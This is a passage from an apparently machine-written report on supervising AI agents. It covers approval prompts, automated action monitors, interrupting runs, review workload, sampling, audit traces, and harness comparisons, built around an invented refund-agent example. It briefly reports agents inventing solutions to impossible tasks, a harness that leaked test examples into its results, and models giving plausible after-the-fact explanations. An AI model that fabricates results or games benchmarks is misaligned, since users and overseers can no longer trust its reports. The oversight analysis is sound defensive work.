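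**Reversible actions.** If the operator can undo an action, nobody has to predict its effect from the command. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user has seen and accepted them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. Another 11 tasks had hidden harmful side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of them, and the user could still reject the changes at the end in the other three.

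This doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as reading a password or sending an email. The shop can cancel a payment only before sending it. It could hold the day's refunds until six in the evening, which would give staff several hours to cancel one and would put two refunds for the same order next to each other on a list. Customers would wait a little longer. But if an employee releases 200 payments with one click, the shop has repeated the problem with Cigna's batch signatures, so the list should highlight unusual cases and include the reason for each.

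Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should show whether and how the user can undo an action. Users could then save their attention for permanent deletions.

**Automated checks.** A model can review every action without fatigue. In Anthropic's two-stage check, a fast filter flags suspicious actions and a slower stage uses reasoning to review them. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together 0.4%. Even at that low rate, false alarms can still outnumber real ones because harmless actions are so common. If ten actions in 10,000 were dangerous (again an invented figure), the check would stop eight or nine of them and about 40 harmless ones.

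*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a check that combines this remedy with the previous one. The check runs the command and records its effects, which a model then judges before the system keeps or discards the result. This avoids guessing a command's effects from its text, but it again works only for actions whose results the system can discard.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they cannot see into and have little control over. Automated review is nevertheless becoming the norm. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on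 three paid plans. A company that allowed one of these products a year ago because it asked before acting should check whether it still does.

Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a business runs on, even though its testers caught 13.6%. According to its earlier post, the check is a substantial improvement for someone who has been skipping the prompts, but arguably a step back for someone who reads every request carefully. People have time to read a few important changes a week carefully, but not hundreds of routine commands a day.

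An operator that adds an automated check also has to decide what happens after a warning. In one of Yan's groups, a model screened the actions first and passed all seven bad ones on to the participants, who approved 46% of them. The prompts didn't recommend an answer. Auto mode usually blocks the action instead of asking a person, and tells the agent to find a safer route. It returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The shop could send a suspicious refund to an employee as an ordinary case, without the agent's figure or an "approve" button.

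## Interrupting agents and reviewing finished work

Someone who doesn't approve an agent's actions in advance can still supervise it by watching a run and stopping it, or by checking the output or the trace once the run is over. Either way, the agent has already done something by the time she acts.

### What a person can still prevent

Stopping a run prevents only the steps that haven't happened yet. If an employee stops the refund agent just after it has looked up the wrong order, no money moves. A few seconds later, the harness has sent the payment instruction, and stopping the run won't recall it. A stop can also cause a new error. If the agent has sent the payment but hasn't yet marked the order as refunded, a colleague who picks up the case may pay again.

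The kettle case is over in about a minute, so the agent would probably have paid before an employee could open the order record and compare the amounts. Interruption works better on long runs. If an agent spends an hour rewriting the shop's returns page, someone who checks after ten minutes can prevent most of the wasted work and keep a bad page offline. The stop button has to halt the control loop directly, because the model may continue after a message asking it to stop.

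Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes lets the reviewer repair the damage from an error and fix the cause before the next case. It can't prevent that first error, so whether it is enough depends on what the reviewer can undo.

| The agent's mistake | What a reviewer can do the next morning |
|---|---|
| Files the case under "late" instead of "damaged" | Change the label |
| Gives $64 in store credit to the wrong customer | Cancel it, unless the customer has spent it |
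| Pays $164 for a $64 kettle | Ask the customer to send back $100 |
| Emails one customer's address to another | Apologise |

A weekly check is enough for wrong labels, but only a check before the email was sent could have protected the address. Someone has to review store credit before the customer spends it. Reversible mistakes also take more work to fix as they accumulate. Changing one label takes seconds, but if the agent has used the wrong one for a month, somebody may have to reopen thousands of cases.

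### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people supervise agents during a run. It uses data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Anthropic sees each call in that sample only in isolation.

A "turn" in this study begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A session counts as fully auto-approved if Claude runs without any manual approval.

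Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method that makes supervision better targeted. In its view, beginners check each action before it runs and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder described the same data less favorably in a heading, writing that experienced users "grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often". These users no longer review every action that would have triggered a prompt, and they interrupt four more turns in a hundred than beginners do.

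The reasons for interrupting only partly support the first reading, because many interruptions have nothing to do with catching a bad action. Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help, and in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step personally.

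Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. The auto-approval data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day, which is unusually heavy use. Some of the trend may come from differences between the people who keep up that pace and those who don't.

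Counting interruptions can't settle either reading, because the count leaves out the errors that nobody stopped. In an invented example, a programmer interrupts 50 of her first 1,000 turns with an agent. Twenty of the 1,000 turns contain a serious error, and she stops 16 of those errors. A year later she gives the agent harder work, interrupts 90 turns in 1,000, and stops 30 serious errors out of 100. Her interruption rate has nearly doubled, but her catch rate has dropped from 80% to 30%, and she now misses 70 errors instead of four. The published trends would fit her case as well as they would fit someone whose catch rate had improved. To tell the two apart, someone would have to recheck a sample of uninterrupted turns.

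Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The company presents that fall as progress and the rise among customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, but then an operator can't judge its own supervision by whether interventions rise or fall.

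The tool-call data suggest that people supervise agents less on difficult work. People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a human who wasn't there. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That average is of little use to the shop because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files dozens of times before it does anything final. In the kettle case, two of the four steps are a payment and a message to a customer.

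Anthropic concludes that rules should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. But the ability to intervene isn't evidence that people do. The conclusion also suits a company that sells agents, although the poor results of Anthropic's approval-prompt experiment support not requiring approval for every action.

### A company that doubled its output

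When agents produce more work, the extra load falls on the people who review it afterward. The best measurements come from programming, where a developer submits each change as a "pull request" that colleagues can review before merging it into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a "2×" target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months by using AI. The company supplied the data, including 196,212 pull requests, but took no part in the analysis.

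The main analysis covers the 564 developers with at least three active months. It compares each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and subtracts the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This removes stable differences between developers, which matters because the early adopters were already far more productive than the rest.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
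|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of changes merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | about 39% | about 21% |

Developers were writing 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025, but AI use doesn't account for all of that increase. He and colleagues' preferred within-developer estimate is a gain of 1.46 times, and stricter methods give smaller gains at adoption. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't reaching the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

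Reviewers fell behind as the company's total volume of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 and its pool of reviewers by only 1.5, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if reviewers had no more time, though some may have read changes carefully before approving them without comment.

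The percentages understate the increase in code that no human reviews. For every 100 changes the company made in early 2025, it later made 310. The number without human review rose roughly ninefold, from about 11 to about 99 (32% of 310). This estimate is rough because the 89% review rate and the 3.1-fold growth in output may not start from exactly the same months. Over the same period, the number of changes with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65.

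He and colleagues found evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower damage. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers opened more bug fixes in the week after an AI-written change, but they also opened more new features, by nearly the same margin. The merge rate is weaker evidence, because the company had loosened its review process by letting software approve some changes. The revert rate has a similar problem, because a developer has to notice a fault before undoing it, and fewer people were looking.

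This was one company, with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, so its gains are probably near the upper end. Evidence on review in public code is patchier. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written changes in popular repositories, though maintainers can read a change without recording a review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers repositories from 224 organisations, found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few prolific accounts may explain it.

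Automated reviewers save people less work than their coverage suggests. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether the AI's comments are valid, which is itself review work.

### Choosing which cases to check

Suppose the refund agent finishes 400 cases a day, and a reviewer needs two minutes to compare one with the order, the policy and the payment record (the shop's figures are again invented). Checking all of them takes 800 minutes, or 13.3 hours. A reviewer with six working hours can check 180 cases, or 45%. In general,

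coverage = (reviewers × hours × 60) ÷ (cases × minutes per case)

If the number of cases doubles to 400 and nothing else changes, the reviewer's coverage falls to 22.5%. She could review all 400 only by spending 54 seconds on each. The shop would then have a record of complete review despite doing less real checking than before.

The coverage figure also assumes that she recognises every mistake she sees. If she recognises only half of them, she finds 22.5% of the errors at 45% coverage.

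So the shop has to choose which 180 cases she checks. In random sampling, a program picks them at random. In risk-based sampling, it picks cases that are more likely to be wrong or would cost more if they were, such as large payments, foreign orders and second refunds for the same order. Suppose 12 of the day's 400 cases are wrong, and the shop's risk rule flags 140 cases, including nine of the wrong ones. If she checks 180 cases at random, she will see 5.4 wrong ones on average, compared with about 9.5 if she checks the 140 flagged cases and a random 40 of the other 260.

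Nearly all of that gain comes from the risky cases. The 40 random checks turn up a wrong case less than once every two days, so a manager might reasonably ask whether they are worth doing.

One reason for the random checks is that the shop would otherwise not review the "safe" cases, which make up 65% of its work, and so would find no errors in them. Over 25 working days, the checks cover 1,000 of the 6,500 safe cases and find about 12 errors, which implies roughly 75 in all.

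Random checks also catch new kinds of failure. A risk rule is usually based on known mistakes, so reviewers keep checking the same kinds of cases. If the vendor changes the model and the agent starts misreading delivery dates on cheap orders, affecting 2% of the safe cases, a rule that selects large payments will never flag them. Forty random checks a day have a 55% chance of including at least one of the affected cases on the first day (1 − 0.98⁴⁰), and a 98% chance within five days.

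The shop must weight the two groups by their share of the work before it reports an error rate, as with the extra foreign orders in a trial. Otherwise, 9.5 errors in 180 checks would give a rate of 5.3%, when the true rate is 3%. Neither the agent nor the vendor should know which safe cases will be drawn at random.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

All these calculations treat the reviewer's ability as fixed, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that "oversight degrades the overseer".

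The argument starts from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about its current state, so they are least prepared in the rare cases where they have to take over. Agents also produce plans, tool calls and messages faster than anyone can read them, so people fall back on quick judgments. Someone who supervises work she has never done may never acquire the skill.

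Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the training will reward confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make careful review even harder.

Their evidence comes from other people's studies. Experienced developers who oversee coding agents treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Users mistake fluent writing or citations for accuracy. In one study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. In first-person accounts, some programmers also describe supervising as stultifying.

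This makes the worry plausible but doesn't establish the size of the effect. Brain connectivity during essay writing is very different from the ability to spot a wrong refund. None of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues describe follows people reviewing agents for months to measure whether they catch fewer errors. The closest measurements, such as those in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, concern attention over a single session, and rest can restore attention but not lost knowledge. The silent approvals at the company that He and colleagues studied are also consistent with a loss of skill, but a doubled workload is enough to explain them.

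Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but note that explanations can be wrong and that no screen design prevents exhaustion after hours of approvals. A third is that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such models. This last reply is weaker for a narrow task like refunds, where an agent could become reliable enough for spot checks without being perfect.

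Besides seeded errors, having reviewers record their own decision first and dropping targets that reward speed, Mitchell and colleagues recommend:

- a break, a change of task or retraining for a reviewer who misses seeded errors
- enforced breaks, and rotation between assisted and unassisted work
- regular practice at the underlying task without AI
- separating reviewers from people who gain when the agent's output goes through

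They warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may use the data for other purposes. There is also some evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI.

Unaided practice is the remedy most specific to loss of skill, and it takes little time. If the shop's reviewer handles ten refund cases from scratch every Friday, at six minutes each, she spends an hour in which she could have done 30 of the week's 900 checks. The shop can measure her accuracy by comparing her decisions with a second employee's. If her accuracy stays steady for a year, the shop has little reason to worry about deskilling. If it falls, the shop will find out before the agent fails in an unfamiliar way.

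### What a trace must contain

A reviewer who checks finished work depends on the trace. For the kettle refund, a useful one would contain:

- the instructions and messages as the model received them, and the versions of the model and the harness
- every action with its full details, its result and the time
- the permission under which the agent acted, and the rule that let the payment through or sent it to a person
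- who approved it, what the screen showed and how long she took
- the payment service's own confirmation
- any later correction, with the reason

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar list and adds that the agent must not be able to alter the record. One safeguard is to store a digital fingerprint of the previous entry with each new one, so that a later change shows up as a mismatch. The paper also notes a conflict with privacy. A full trace includes customers' personal data, so the shop needs to limit who can open it and how long it keeps the data.

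Many existing logs lack much of the detail that reviewers need. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to run stored agent logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so the program couldn't test a rule such as "no payment before approval". It could only flag types of action that tend to be risky.

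Even a fuller trace doesn't by itself show why a run failed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, on a collection of failed runs by groups of agents, the best of three early methods identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases. An opinion piece in the Observer points out that a model asked to explain its answer will produce a plausible reason after the fact, which may not be what drove the answer. The piece also notes that when several companies' systems work in a chain, each may log its own part while none records what one passed to the next. In the shop's case, the agent's log could show a request for $64 and the payment service's log a payment of $164, with no record of where the figure changed.

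The Observer piece argues that a person can read the output of five agents, but a company with 30 is only sampling it, and with 300 "nobody is reading everything, and the log is all you have". A log is valuable in a dispute or an investigation, but it doesn't stop or correct a payment. If the refund agent pays the same customer twice on the 2nd of the month, a perfect trace will contain both payments that evening, but the error can still go unnoticed until an accountant finds the shortfall on the 30th.

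Ordinary code can check some of the log and raise an alert, for example about a duplicate refund. But an unread alert is no better than the log alone. A vendor or manager who offers the log as evidence of oversight should be able to say who read it last month, how many cases they opened, and what they changed as a result.

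## What each part of the system contributes

The price of the refund agent covers a model, a harness, connections to the shop's order and payment systems, and perhaps an engineer to call when something breaks. To find out how much one of these contributes, the shop has to change only that one, keep the tasks, budget and grading rule fixed, and compare the results. Researchers call this an ablation.

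Suppose the shop tries two models, each in a plain harness that its own engineer wrote and in a paid one (all the shop's figures are again invented):

| | Plain harness | Paid harness | Gain from the paid harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Model B | 74% | 76% | 2 points |
| Gain from model B | 14 points | 6 points | |

The value of the paid harness depends on the model. With 10,000 cases a month, and $4 of staff time saved for each extra case the agent gets right, the harness is worth $4,000 a month with model A and $800 with model B. If it costs $3,000 a month, the shop should buy it only if it uses A. Switching from A to B in the shop's own plain harness is worth $5,600 a month, so the shop does best to switch models and keep that harness unless B costs much more to run.

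A vendor that demonstrates its harness with model A can truthfully claim a ten-point gain. The shop should ask for the same comparison with the model it intends to use, run on enough cases. In a trial of 200, a two-point difference is four cases, which could easily be luck.

### Six models in four products

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger version of this comparison on 94 tasks drawn from the work of seven companies. The researchers spent about a month with each company, working out what it wanted and how to grade the results. In one task, the agent picks six of 24 job applicants for interview, and the grader compares its choice with the company's actual shortlist. In another, it searches a catalogue of 2,000 circuit boards for the cheapest set that meets a list of requirements. In others, it produces investment reports, small apps or the visit dates in a clinical trial.

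Six models and four commercial products make 24 possible pairs. Lu and colleagues ran 14 of them, chosen for how widely people use them and what they cost to test. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and weight six fields of work equally.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.4 | 53.5 | 61.3 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.5 | 47.6 | 54.9 | – |
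| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.8 | – | 49.9 | – |
| GLM-5 | 48.7 | 49.9 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.9 | 43.1 | – | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.9 | – | – | – |

Lu and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that the harness matters as much as the model. Within Claude Code, the choice of model changes the score by 25 points. The choice of product changes the score by 15 points for GPT-5.2 and 11 for Opus 4.6, but by only about one point each for Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The products also suit different models. A company that switched from Claude Code to GitHub Copilot would gain 15 points with GPT-5.2 but lose three with Opus 4.6.

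Only the best pair, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, was run three times. The published 95% interval for its score, 62.6 to 66.2, covers only one standard deviation either side of the average. The usual 95% interval for three runs would be about 60 to 69, so its lead over Cursor could be due to chance, but its lead over Codex is much too large for that.

Opus 4.6 also graded many of the tasks and may have favoured its own answers. Two human experts agreed with its verdicts on 85% and 90% of the points they checked. In each of the three products that ran several models, Opus 4.6 also scored highest in procurement, where programs check the constraints and the cost. Its lead is probably real, though it may be smaller than the gap in the averages.

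Running the same task with the same model in two products can help show whether a fault lies in the model or the product. Opus 4.6 gave figures from an older funding round when asked about a start-up's latest one in both Claude Code and Cursor, which suggests that the fault lies in the model. GPT-5.2 scored 0.4 out of 1 on a research task in Codex and 0 in Claude Code. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to Codex's instructions, which encourage the model to keep searching. Before paying for a fix, the shop could run a refund case that its agent keeps getting wrong through the same model in a second product.

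Scores differed widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. No pair scored above 39 at selecting job applicants, while two reached 88 in procurement. Even in procurement, when contradictory requirements made a solution impossible, the agents made one up in most of their answers.

Lu and colleagues also convert scores into dollar values. They estimate that people would need 2,420 hours to complete the 94 tasks. By their estimate, the best pair delivers work worth $110,000 to $165,000, and the worst delivers work worth $70,000 to $105,000. This method values a report that scores 60 at 60% of its price, although a client might refuse to pay for it at all.

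### Parts inside the harness

A comparison of whole products can't show which part of a harness helped. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with a harness whose only tool ran commands, and had an agent improve it over ten rounds while the model, GPT-5.4, stayed fixed. In each round, the agent read an analysis of the previous runs, edited the harness and predicted which tasks its edits would fix. The predictions were tested in the next round, and edits that had failed were reversed. The success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

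They then put each of four improved parts into the original harness by itself.

| Part added to the original harness | Success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | – |
| Long-term memory: 12 lessons from earlier runs | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools: a much larger command tool that also shows hints from nearby files | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Middleware: code that makes the agent check its work before it finishes | 71.9% | +2.2 |
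| System prompt: 79 lines of general rules | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All four | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The three separate gains add up to 11.1 points, but all four parts together gained 7.3. Lin and colleagues explain that memory, middleware and the system prompt all push the agent to verify its work, so combining them wastes steps on repeated checks. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone scored 63.3% and the full set scored 53.3%. A vendor that adds up the gains from its separately priced modules will therefore tend to overstate their combined benefit.

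These differences are small, and the test has only 89 tasks. Each task is worth 1.1 points, so the loss from the system prompt amounts to about two tasks and the gain from memory to about five. The agent had also tuned the harness on the same tasks that produced the scores. On SWE-bench Verified, which it had not used for tuning, the tuned harness scored 75.6%, compared with 75.2% for the original, and used 12% fewer tokens, the units of text that providers bill for. The results don't show that instructions are worthless. The new rules relied partly on the other three parts, which were missing when Lin and colleagues tested the prompt alone, and an agent that handles refunds still needs to be given the refund policy.

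In *Beyond the Model* (September 2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues added parts to Mini-SWE-Agent, the small harness described earlier. They ran two models on all 200 tasks in ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a program that behaves like an existing one.

| Part added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.6 points | +3.5 points |
| Helper agents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
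| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All the parts together | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| For comparison: Claude Code | +9.5 | +7.6 |

General-purpose helper agents, with roles such as architect or tester, made the results worse. Context compression, which shortens the history, reduced the text sent to the model by 54% and 77%, but Hu and colleagues suspect that it removed requirements the agent still needed. Compression may still be worthwhile when cases are long and mistakes do little harm. The refund agent finishes the kettle case in four steps, so it has almost nothing to compress.

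Better tools helped in both experiments, and neither showed a gain from adding only general rules or only general-purpose helpers. These parts were all made for coding agents. For the refund agent, the equivalent of a better file tool might be an order search that finds "VortexLabs" when a customer types "Vortex Labs".

### Accuracy and the bill

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which totaled about $40,000. On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper model was at least as accurate as the most expensive one tested. In data analysis for scientific research, o4-mini scored 27%, while GPT-5 scored 30% and cost about five times as much.

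On a web browsing test, the SeeAct harness with GPT-5 cost $171 and Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two points. Kapoor and colleagues present this price difference as an effect of the harness, but the model changed too, so the harness may not explain all of it. Their other finding from the same test is more useful to a buyer. Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so neither harness was better for every model.

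Harnesses built for one kind of task usually do better than a general harness running the same model. They did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a set of software bugs and in nine of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to reproduce the results of published research. The general harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

A specialised harness can lose its advantage. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post about the leaderboard, describes how an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness that used Claude Code, a general coding product. This setup did far better than the specialised harness, and after three days of checking, the leaderboard's team declared the benchmark solved. Part of the improvement came from correcting grading errors rather than from the new harness.

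The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page also lets readers compare models in the same harness. Switching from Opus 4.1 to its successor, Opus 4.5, raised the score on CORE-Bench Hard from 42% to 78% and cut the cost from $332 to $87. Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, scored 62% for $68. According to *CORE-Bench Hard*, these costs do not account for the discount that providers give for text they have already processed, so the real bills may have been lower.

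### Eight places to spend the money

The shop can spend its budget on eight parts, which differ greatly in how easily it could supply them itself.

| Part | What it does for the refund agent | Building or replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Supplies the model that chooses each action | The shop can't build a model but can rent a different one, if the harness allows it |
| Control loop | Calls the model, runs the actions and stops | Easy to write or copy |
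| Data connections | Reach the orders, the policy and the payment service | Ready-made for common systems; custom work for old or unusual ones |
| Domain test set | Shows whether the agent, or a change to it, works | Needs the shop's own cases and its staff's verdicts |
| Permission controls | Block payments that break a rule | Short rules, but every route to the money needs one |
| Monitoring | Records runs and raises alerts | Storage is easy; somebody has to read the records |
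| Human review | Stops or repairs wrong payments | The shop can train its own staff or hire others |
| Support | Gets the agent working again after a failure | A vendor, a contractor or an engineer on call |

The evidence is strongest for model access, because changing the model produced the largest differences in both *AlphaEval* and the leaderboard. But money is better spent on the right to change models than on the most expensive model. A contract that tied the shop to one model would have kept it on Opus 4.1.

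Spending on the loop itself is the hardest to justify. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the small harness already had a working loop, and the gains came from what they added to it.

An agent with a good model can still fail if its data connections are poor. On three of the leaderboard's benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks, though some of those tasks may have failed for other reasons. Some of the work of connecting agents to data is becoming easier to reuse. Barbaste and colleagues found that eight of their eleven harnesses supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. If the shop builds its order search to that standard, it can probably keep the search when it changes vendors.

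A test set is cheap compared with an installation fee, but few companies seem to have a good one. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 AI product companies connected with a start-up accelerator between December 2025 and January 2026. Seven had no explicit criteria for judging their product, nine relied on a small set of examples that they inspected by hand, and only three had a structured test set that ran automatically. In 19, developers did the testing alongside their other work. Seventeen had low confidence that a new version was better after they changed a model or its instructions. The accelerator had invited 50 companies, most of them young, so the proportions may not hold for larger firms. Still, a shop that buys an AI product can't assume that its vendor knows whether an update improved it.

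None of these experiments measured the benefit of permission controls. Hu and colleagues deliberately left them out, and a benchmark score wouldn't show the benefit anyway. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card number. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, and Gertler and colleagues both say that software, not the prompt, should enforce such limits. In an afternoon, an engineer could cap refunds at the price of the order. A cap in the payment service will still work if the shop later changes its model or harness.

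The best evidence for monitoring comes from the leaderboard team's reading of its own traces. Some agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card. One harness for airline customer service contained examples from the test, which invalidated its results. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs. A language model did most of the reading, and people checked a sample of what it flagged. A smaller company could divide the work the same way.

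The value of human review depends on the catch rate. If 300 of the shop's 10,000 monthly outcomes are wrong and each costs $60, reviewers who catch 15% save $2,700 a month, less than the $4,000 their time costs. At a catch rate of 50% they would save $9,000, so a shop with the lower rate should spend money on raising it before hiring a second reviewer.

Support is the hardest part to value in advance because it depends on future failures. The shop can ask the vendor, and then one of its other customers, when the vendor's last five outages happened and how long each repair took.

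### Building or buying the harness

One reason to build a harness is that a control loop needs little code. Barbaste and colleagues include a working harness of 90 lines that anyone can copy and adapt, and most of the production teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* had written their own. Operators also seem able to build the parts that improve results. The harness that Hu and colleagues assembled achieved about four fifths of Claude Code's gain over the small harness, with both models. An operator that owns its harness can also read its code, change models freely and decide what to log.

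The reason to buy a harness is to get what a short loop leaves out. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that the smallest harness differs from production systems more in safety, failure recovery and cost control than in completing tasks. The 15-line refund loop shown earlier could complete the kettle case, but it could also issue the refund twice after a timeout or lose its own instructions. An engineer can fix both faults once she knows about them. A vendor with hundreds of customers has probably already seen them, along with others that the shop would discover one at a time.

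The four-fifths figure does little to answer this. It comes from a coding benchmark that doesn't test recovery or permissions. Hu and colleagues also designed some of the parts for that benchmark, while Claude Code has to work for all its users. The figure is good evidence that a small team can match most of a commercial harness's performance on a known kind of task, but it doesn't show who would repair the harness if it failed outside working hours.

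Maintenance may therefore determine whether building an agent is cheaper than buying one. The shop's vendor charges $144,000 for installation and about $8,000 a month. Suppose that building the same agent takes 1,000 hours at $80 an hour, or $80,000, and that the shop then pays $2,000 a month for model access. If maintenance takes 75 hours a month at the same rate, the two options have equal running costs, and building remains $64,000 cheaper. If it takes 150 hours, the shop's own agent costs $6,000 a month more to run than the vendor's, which cancels the initial saving in less than eleven months. Anyone who proposes to build should have to defend an estimate of the maintenance hours and name the person who will do the work after the original engineer leaves.

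The shop can rent the harness and still own its test cases, its limits in the payment service and a copy of the log, which it would need to judge the vendor or leave it. Leaving a vendor has become easier among coding agents. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex can import sessions and settings from Claude Code, and that OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as interchangeable engines. A buyer of customer-service software should ask whether its vendor offers anything similar, since a harness that is easy to replace is a safer purchase.

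### When the model changes

A better model can make part of a harness redundant. Hu and colleagues compared the small harness with OpenCode, a full product, on 300 software bugs. OpenCode scored about six points higher with the oldest of five Qwen models and 2.7 points higher with the newest. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they moved their improved harness to other models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, gained 10.1 points, while GPT-5.4 at a different reasoning setting gained 2.3.

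Harnesses will probably still matter as models improve. With DeepSeek's models, OpenCode's advantage on the bugs first grew and then almost vanished. But on two sets of more open-ended tasks, weaker models gained little from OpenCode, and only stronger ones benefited consistently. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in any of these comparisons, scored 37 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness that preserved its reasoning. Better models may no longer need the parts of a harness that correct their mistakes, such as reminders to check an amount, but benefit more from the parts that give them information or room to work.

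Model updates can also break a working harness. Kapoor and colleagues report that OpenAI stopped accepting one setting for its o3 and o4-mini models, and several harnesses that sent it failed. Some providers replaced a model without notice and kept the same name. A harness can fit one configuration too closely. Lin and colleagues had tuned theirs to the time limit and one reasoning setting of GPT-5.4. At the highest reasoning setting, the model worked for longer, more runs hit the limit, and the gain fell from 7.3 points to 2.3.

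The effects of a repair are also hard to predict. In Lin and colleagues' study, the agent that edited the harness predicted about half of the tasks its changes would fix, but only 11% of the tasks they would break. Human engineers may do better, but the shop has no reason to rely on that, so it needs to run the regression tests after a repair too.

The shop can also use the same run to switch off one paid part at a time. If a module that prompts the model to reconsider each amount no longer changes any of the 200 outcomes, the shop can probably stop paying for it. The shop should keep the check for duplicate payments even if it never fires during the test, because 200 cases are too few to include many of the timeouts it guards against.

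## What an accepted result costs and what a contract can secure

The vendor's fee is only one part of what the refund agent costs the shop, and it may not be the largest. When every case has to end in a result that the shop accepts, the average cost is

cost per case = *r* + *m·w* + *q·h* + *e·d*

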